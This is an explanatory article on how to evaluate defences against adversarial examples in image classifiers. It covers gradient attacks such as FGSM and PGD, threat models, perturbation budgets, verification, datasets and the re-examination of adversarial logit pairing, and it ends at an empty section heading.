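# How to evaluate defences against adversarial examples fairly

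## Adversarial examples, defences and why testing them is hard

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a model labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first showed this weakness in neural networks in 2013. It matters wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, for instance when a malware filter passes a malicious program as harmless.

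A defence is a change to a model, its training or its inputs that is intended to prevent such errors. Researchers have published hundreds of defences, and many failed when someone tested them harder. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, where changes to the input are easy to make and measure.

### Images, classifiers and small changes

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set. It receives the image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the list holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit file, each is a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why fractions with a denominator of 255 appear in this literature.

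A pixel with the values (120, 200, 64) is a shade of green. An attacker with a limit of 4/255 may move each value up or down by at most four steps, so red can range from 116 to 124, green from 196 to 204, and blue from 60 to 68. The attacker may do this to every pixel at once.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of a change, as measured by a norm. Suppose a pixel's three values change by (+4, −4, +2). The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change, here 4, and a budget of 4/255 limits this norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6. The ℓ0 "norm" counts the values that changed, here 3.

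An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for a classifier h if ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ y, where x is the original image and y is its correct label. Many papers also require that h classifies x correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the underlying assumption that a small enough change leaves the true label as it was, so a new answer is a mistake.

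Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles both figures for 30 defended models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With a budget of 4/255, the models averaged 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks.

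### Gradients and the two basic attacks

An attacker has to decide whether to raise or lower each of an image's 150,528 colour values. There are too many combinations to try, but the gradient of the model's loss gives a good guess. The loss, L, is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, is a list of slopes, one for each colour value. If a slope is positive, raising that value a little raises the loss; if it is negative, lowering the value does. Backpropagation, which is also used in ordinary training, computes all the slopes in a single pass. The attacker then adjusts the image to raise the loss and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

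Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every colour value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For the panda, a budget of about 1/255 of the colour range was enough.

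A classifier small enough to work by hand shows the mechanism. Let its input be a single pixel, and let it compute the score

s = 3 · red − 2 · green + 1 · blue − 10

and answer "panda" if s is positive, "gibbon" otherwise. For the pixel (120, 200, 64) the score is 360 − 400 + 64 − 10 = 14, so the answer is "panda", which we take to be correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the slopes have the opposite signs to the weights: minus, plus, minus. With a budget of four steps FGSM produces (116, 204, 60). The score is now 348 − 408 + 60 − 10 = −10, and the answer is "gibbon". The drop of 24 equals the budget times the summed sizes of the weights, 4 × (3 + 2 + 1).

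No other change within the budget could lower the score further, because each value is already at the worst end of its range. FGSM is therefore exact for a linear classifier like this one, and if it fails, every other permitted change fails too. With a budget of two steps, the score drops by 12, to 2, so no permitted change can fool the classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on the scale from 0 to 1.

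The same arithmetic explains how faint changes can shift the score so far. If the classifier has 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of 2 or −2, a budget of four steps per input lets FGSM shift the score by 4 × 2 × 150,528, or about 1.2 million. If each input instead moves four steps up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 3,100. A model can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a pattern of the same strength that lines up with its weights.

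Deep networks are not linear. Their slopes change as the image changes, so one long step may follow a direction that was right only at the start. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as an attack built for speed, and evaluators now lean on a repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

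x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a red value starts at 120 and the budget is 4, Π changes 125 to 124. Testers commonly repeat the whole run from several random starting points within the budget. To target a particular wrong label t, an attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

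Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how good PGD is by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with far higher loss that PGD does not find.

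### Kinds of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the model is learning and trains it to label them correctly. Input transformation alters every incoming image, for example by smoothing it or reducing its colour depth, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Randomisation makes part of the computation random, for example by adding fresh noise to the image or the network's weights, so that the attacker cannot predict it exactly. Detection flags or rejects inputs that appear manipulated. Purification passes the image through a second model that reconstructs a clean version before classification. Certification proves mathematically, for a given image and budget, that no permitted change alters the model's output label.

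Designers also combine these, and a combination can be harder to test than its parts.

### Why nobody can simply compute the answer

Robust accuracy concerns every permitted change, so it is a worst case. For N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ min { 1[h(x′) = yᵢ] : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is over all permitted versions of an image, so the image scores 0 if any one of them fools the classifier. Adversarial training has the same structure but uses the loss instead of this 0-or-1 score. The attack searches for the change that maximises the loss, and training searches for the weights that keep this maximum low.

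A random sample makes it easy to estimate an average, but not a minimum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Checking every permitted input is also infeasible. With a budget of 4/255, each colour value can take nine settings, so one photograph has up to 9 to the power of 150,528 permitted versions, a number with more than 143,000 digits.

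Cleverer methods check whole regions of images at once. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged (the unit is "on") and turn a negative one into zero (the unit is "off"). Once it is clear which units are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to check. But a naive check may have to cover every combination of on and off, which gives up to 2ⁿ sub-problems for a network with n ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

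Checking a network can be faster in practice than in the worst case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, first prove for most units that no permitted change to the image can switch them on or off, and then search only over the rest. In one network for handwritten digits, with 4,804 units, about 121 per image remained, and the check took 3.5 seconds on average. In a network of the same design trained with PGD examples, about 546 remained, and each image took 136 seconds. The time therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size.

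Nine years of work have extended what verification can prove, but it is still limited. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the winning tool on six small image networks trained to make proofs possible. Given 1,000 seconds per image, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 checks undecided. For the hardest network, which was tested on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it proved 60.28% of cases and left 14.33% undecided, so the true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million weights and takes images of 150,528 values. It came with 18 test cases, and the easiest let the attacker change only one pixel.

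### What a failed attack is worth

For a large network, the tester therefore attacks the model and counts how often the attacks succeed. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, because anyone can check that the altered image is within the budget and that the model mislabels it. When every attempt fails, another attack might still succeed, so the measured share of images on which every attempt failed is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Bunzel's average of 46.69% is one such upper bound.

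The exact results of Tjeng and colleagues show how far a model's true robust accuracy can be below the upper bound given by an attack. They took four small digit classifiers of the same design, each trained to withstand a different perturbation budget, determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the budget, and compared the results with those from PGD.

| Budget ε (values from 0 to 1) | Robust accuracy measured with PGD | True robust accuracy |
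|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was nearly right at the smallest budget but almost ten percentage points too high at the largest, even though these networks contained nothing designed to obstruct an attack. A defence that distorts the gradients, by accident or on purpose, can make the error much larger.

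An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists, but also because it took too few steps, the gradient pointed the wrong way, or the code had a bug. The final count of failures doesn't distinguish between these causes. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has written yet.

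Stopping known attacks does little to show that a defence is secure. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares it to fixing a broken cipher by shifting each letter 14 places instead of 13. The old decryption program no longer works, but the message is no safer.

### Three demands on a test

In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) based their evaluation of randomised defences on three requirements that also apply to many other kinds of defence.

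A fair test should be run at a realistic scale. The evaluation used VGG19, a full-size network, and ImageNet photographs. Exact checking is infeasible at this scale, and a defence has to work on the kind of model people deploy. A fair test should also use several strong attacks, and the evaluation used six. Any attack gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, so the tester has to make that bound as low as possible.

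They also asked for several scores: accuracy on adversarial images, accuracy on clean images, how rarely one adversarial example fools many separately randomised copies of the model, and how much time and memory the defence uses. It is too easy to do well on a single score. For example, a classifier that answers "panda" to every picture always gives the same answer under attack, but with a thousand equally common categories it is right only one time in a thousand.

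## Stating the attacker and the changes a defence must withstand

A test can refute a defence only if the designers have said which attacker it should stop. This statement, called the threat model, sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the network's weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attackers by similar criteria.

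### Goal, knowledge and abilities

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. With a thousand categories, 999 answers to a panda photograph count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so a model usually looks more robust against targeted attacks. In some applications only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware filter may worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but care little about attacks that get harmless programs blocked.

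Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model, its weights and how the defence works, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Researchers use these words for slightly different things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a re-examination of nine published defences, therefore lists the separate items that a defender may reveal or withhold:

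- the model's architecture and its weights
- the training algorithm and the training data
- for a randomised defence, the random values themselves or only their distribution
- if the weights are secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and whether the reply contains scores or only the top label.

On this account, a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least query access and knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm. It also sets no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power. If an attacker needs one second to fool one defence and ten seconds to fool another, the two defences are equally robust.

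The attacker's abilities are the changes that the threat model permits, which in most image research means any change within a perturbation budget.

### Making a vague claim testable

Suppose the designers of a defence write: "Our method makes image classifiers robust to adversarial attacks." Nobody can refute this. If an attack succeeds, the designers can reply that it changed the image too much, or that the attacker knew too much. A testable version would be:

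> Our published model correctly classifies at least 60% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 to obtain any wrong label. The attacker knows the model's weights, code and training method.

Anyone can now refute the claim by producing 4,001 images that the model mislabels, each within 8/255 of a different test image. Test images that the model mislabels without any change count towards this total.

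Designers also have to publish every setting so that other people can rebuild the defence exactly. The surest way is to release the code and the trained model. Only four of the defences that *Obfuscated Gradients* examined came with complete source code.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works. They call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. A cipher's users keep the key secret but assume that everyone knows the algorithm, because replacing a leaked key is much quicker than designing a new system.

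Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to defences against adversarial examples. A defender may keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for each input qualifies, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. A fixed secret vector added to the model's output scores does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. If the attacker expects scores of 2.0 and 5.0 for an image and observes 2.7 and 4.6, the secret values are +0.7 and −0.4.

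Another advantage of white-box tests is that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, since the white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can. A defence that withstands a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

Most real attackers know far less, however. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both inspect their model and send it inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that do not need access to the model's internals. Many published black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and a similar share allowed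 any number. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, add that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and call for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account.

These findings help a company decide how urgently it needs a defence. They are a weaker reason to test the defence against a poorly informed attacker, because such a test loses its value once the model's weights leak or the company publishes them.

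### Does secrecy help?

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what a defender loses by disclosing only whether the model has a defence. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker cannot query the target and instead builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, called a surrogate, hoping that they also fool the target. The experiments covered nine attacks and 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

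Attackers generally did better when their surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the share of ImageNet images that the target misclassified under VNI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM designed to transfer between models.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

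Fenaux and colleagues treated these figures as payoffs in a game. If the defender moves first and the attacker sees the choice (a Stackelberg game), the defender does best with a defended model, the attacker responds with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If both choose without seeing the other's move, the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The defender then uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time so that the attacker can't predict which model it will face. The expected error rate in this case is 36.07%, so disclosing the defender's choice raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

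It made results worse by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, results were no worse on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points worse on ImageNet.

This benefit is small, comes from a narrow kind of secrecy, and does not contradict Kerckhoffs' principle. The study did not examine white-box attacks or the disclosure of how a defence works. In a zero-sum game like this one, the defender could publish the 21.53% figure and lose nothing, as long as each individual choice stayed secret. The principle allows such a secret because it is easy to replace, provided that attackers cannot infer it from the model's answers.

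The same experiments also show that testing against an uninformed attacker can make a defence look stronger than it is. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack using an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.61 points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points.

### Choosing the norm and the budget

The norm should fit the changes an attacker could make. The ℓ∞ norm suits faint noise spread over a whole picture. The ℓ0 norm suits a sticker that covers a few pixels completely, or data with yes-or-no features, where a single value cannot change by a small amount.

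For ε, most researchers follow convention. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Shared values make results comparable, but they need a better justification than habit. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that researchers appear to have chosen budgets arbitrarily for each dataset, and proposes to derive them from the attack's relative success:

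η(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (clean accuracy)

If clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 45%, η is 0.5. A tester can choose a target η and look for the ε that produces it. This controls how hard the test is for a given model, but it does not show whether the altered images still belong to their original classes.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, states that the budget ε should be small enough that an altered image keeps the class of the original. One check is to measure the distance between images with different labels. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, some altered image lies within ε of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) applied this check to four standard datasets and found that, apart from a handful of faulty examples, the smallest distances were three to seven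 times the usual ε.

Even if a dataset passes this check, the budget can be too large, because an attacker can create images that resemble nothing in the dataset. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, the two largest at which Tjeng and colleagues had checked their digit classifiers. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the budget. People then labelled the altered images, and an attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

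| Budget ε | Program changed the digit people saw | Researchers changed it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then tried the images on a certified model, which provably kept the correct label on 87% of the test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the handmade images for that budget, the model's labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten digits. The proof was sound, because the model did keep its original answer, but the picture now showed a different digit. A budget this large rewards a model for ignoring changes that turn one digit into another.

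No simple norm avoids the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that always agrees with human labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

### The limits of the CIFAR-10 test

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found altered classes at the conventional budget too. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was only about 71%, when clean accuracy was close to 100%. To see whether larger models and more data would close the gap, they adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. For artificial images as good as real ones, one formula reduces to

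L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

The formulas helped them choose an efficient size for a new model, which set a record of 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its clean accuracy was 93.68%. The formulas also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

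Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the cause of this ceiling in the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled each one. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, often because the image now looked like a different animal or object.

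If people correctly labelled every image that the model got right, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked images would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273).

The corrected score is uncertain. There were just three judges, all from the research team, and they looked only at images the model got wrong, so removing images could only raise the model's score. Some of the 7,371 answers counted as correct may also be wrong, because the attack may have changed the picture's class, as in the MNIST experiment. The study still gives good reason to doubt that 100% is attainable at 8/255. Testers can check their own budget by asking people to label a sample of the attacked images. They can also plot results at many budgets as a robustness curve, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends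 over reporting a single ε.

### Are small changes the right test?

Even a well-chosen budget may not match any real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may change it slightly. They compared these rules with what attackers of real systems want to do.

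| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that people cannot detect | No convincing example found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that does not arouse suspicion | A disguised face that security guards accept as real |
| Any input with a required payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
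| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

A common justification for research on small changes is that someone might alter a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it swaps dark values for bright ones along sharp edges, so the ℓ∞ change can be very large.

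*Defense Against the Dark Arts* accepts much of this criticism. It describes the small-change test as a toy game for basic research, useful because it is clear and hard to win, not as a model of real security problems.

Carlini and colleagues reply that a model which fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. This argument assumes that the more realistic attacker can also make those small changes. For example, an attacker who may make any change that leaves a panda recognisable may also make every change of up to 4/255, so robust accuracy against this attacker cannot be higher than at 4/255. The argument is weaker for an attacker who cannot control each pixel exactly, such as a vandal whose sticker reaches the model only through a car's camera. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but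 not sufficient, and say that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

The reply justifies rejecting defences that fail against small changes. It doesn't show that a better score makes a product safer, particularly if the improvement makes something else worse. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists faint noise but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

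### Testing several kinds of change

Including other kinds of change can make the test more realistic. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack. Three used the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched the image elastically, exploited JPEG compression in two ways, or limited a measure of perceived difference. Each type had 20 strengths, making 180 attacks.

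Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each model with a specialist, a modest network that they had trained against that particular attack. The score is

100 × (accuracy of the tested model) / (accuracy of the specialist)

If the tested model gets 30% right and the specialist gets 60%, the score is 50. The best average score over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The worst-case score counts only the attack on which a model does worst relative to the specialist, and the best result was 3.30. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model with that score was right at most 3.3% of the time under that attack, while random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time.

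Different models led the two rankings. The model with the best average had a clean accuracy of 88.87%, and the one with the best worst case had only 72.47%. Attacks that moved or stretched parts of the image were generally the hardest to withstand. A designer who knows which attacks to expect can train a model against them, but none of the 16 models had been trained on all nine types, so the benchmark partly measured how well they withstood unfamiliar attacks. The benchmark's main limitation is that running 180 attacks on each model took too much computation for large networks or ImageNet.

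### Judging a defence by its own claim

A low score on such a benchmark does not necessarily refute what a defence's designers claimed. If they claimed robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, an elastic distortion that fools the model reveals a practical weakness but does not disprove their claim.

As a general rule, Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken only if the attack stays within the stated threat model. In their example, a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who instead limits the ℓ∞ change to 0.1 may go far beyond that claim. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and moving each by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 change of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Such an experiment can still be worth publishing, but according to *Obfuscated Gradients*, researchers who test a defence under different conditions should say so.

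The rule also gives designers an incentive to claim very little. They could promise robustness only against attackers who are unaware of the defence, so no informed attack would count as a break. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, and regard resisting one as the bare minimum. Readers can accept that nobody has broken such a claim and still reject the defence, because the claim excludes the attackers who matter.

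## Choosing the network and the dataset

A defence that works on small images of digits may fail on photographs, and it may work in one network but not another. Testers therefore need to choose a network and a dataset that resemble those the defence would encounter in use, or limit their claims to what they tested.

### Three standard datasets

Most tests use MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles, or ImageNet's photographs, which include many breeds of dog.

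| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual image size | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Usual ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Images in a full test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of testing | Very low | Moderate | High |

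Some researchers compromise with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

The computation needed for a test is roughly the number of images, times the random starts per image, times the attack steps per start, times the computation for one gradient, which is much greater for a large network. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked 1,000 MNIST images with up to 10,000 random starts of 200 steps each, or up to two billion gradients. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet they used at most 100 starts of 400 steps, or 40 million gradients.

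Even on ImageNet, testing takes little compute compared with adversarial training, so anyone who can train such a model can also attack it properly. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) puts a full training run of 300 passes through the data at about three weeks on eight V100 graphics processors (GPUs). ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and training against a three-step attack takes four gradients per image per pass, so the run needs about 1.5 billion gradients. A test on 1,000 images with 100 steps and five random starts needs 500,000, about one three-thousandth as many.

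### Why results on small images may not carry over

MNIST is unusually easy to defend because most of its pixels are pure black (0) or pure white (1). If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, black pixels stay at or below 0.3 and white pixels stay at or above 0.7, so rounding to the nearest whole number restores both. A network can learn a similar rule. Rounding doesn't help with photographs, where 120 and 124 on a scale of 0 to 255 are equally plausible values for a pixel. ImageNet also has many classes that resemble each other, so an attacker may only have to make the network mistake one breed of dog for another.

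Several defences have lost much of their effect on larger images. One is JumpReLU, which replaces a network's ReLUs with units that also turn small positive numbers into zero. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) report in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* that it works well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, training a network's gradients to resemble typical images of each class made networks more robust on small datasets but helped only a little on Tiny ImageNet.

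The choice of network can matter just as much. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues studied a defence that penalises large gradients during training, which most researchers considered much weaker than adversarial training. On ImageNet, the defence gave Swin-B, a modern transformer with smoothly responding units, 51.58% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adversarial training reached 56.12%, but the penalty needed only about 63% as much compute. In ResNet-50, an older network whose units (ReLUs) switch on and off, the same penalty sharply reduced clean accuracy and barely improved robustness. With smooth units in place of the ReLUs, it did almost as well as adversarial training. A tester who tried only the original ResNet-50 would have rejected a method that works in newer networks.

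### Adversarial logit pairing: a large test with weak attacks

Using a large dataset does not make up for weak attacks, as the history of adversarial logit pairing (ALP) shows. By early 2018, adversarial training with PGD had worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried it on ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and added a penalty of their own.

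The penalty concerns a network's logits, the raw scores it computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give a panda photograph and its altered copy the same label. It doesn't teach the network that the copy is closer to that photograph than to other pictures of pandas. ALP therefore also penalises any difference between the two sets of logits:

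loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, m is the number of image pairs in a training batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original image has logits of (5, 2) for "panda" and "gibbon" and the altered copy has (3, 4), the squared differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8. With λ = 0.5, this pair adds 4 to the sum before averaging.

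Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network on 53 GPUs for about six days. They tested it with eight attacks, each aimed at a particular wrong label, and reported the lowest accuracy. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times today's standard, accuracy was 1.5% for the best earlier defence, 3.9% for adversarial training and 27.9% for their method, adversarial logit pairing (ALP).

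Each of the eight attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so it could move a colour value by at most 20/255 in total. The permitted range was 32/255 wide, so if a random start put a value near one end, the attack could not reach the other.

Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model that ALP's designers had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 cut the model's accuracy sharply. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than for an undefended network. The attack needed more steps but still succeeded.

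ALP's designers accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues' code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, gives the image size as only 64 by 64 pixels. Their re-test refuted the robustness claim only for the released model and did not check the published 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues then attacked a second released model, which its designers had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, and it failed in the same way.

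| Tester | Model | Attack | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception-v3, unreleased | Up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Released ImageNet model | Up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Released Tiny ImageNet model | 10 steps, one start | 31.8% |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Same model | 400 steps, 100 starts | 3.6% |

Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own models on three datasets. The table compares adversarial training with a version of ALP that applies the pairing penalty but otherwise learns only from clean images.

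| Dataset and budget | ALP on clean images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 76.5/255 | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | 0.8% | 16.3% |

If ALP had been tested only on MNIST, it would have looked like a full substitute for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result means little, because a model that gives every picture the same label scores 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, ALP collapsed even though the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, which made them easier to withstand.

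Adding adversarial logit pairing (ALP) to adversarial training helped in some cases. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended making half of the training images adversarial. With that mixture, ALP raised robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all of the training images were adversarial, ALP raised robust accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% and reduced clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

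### The ImageNet test today

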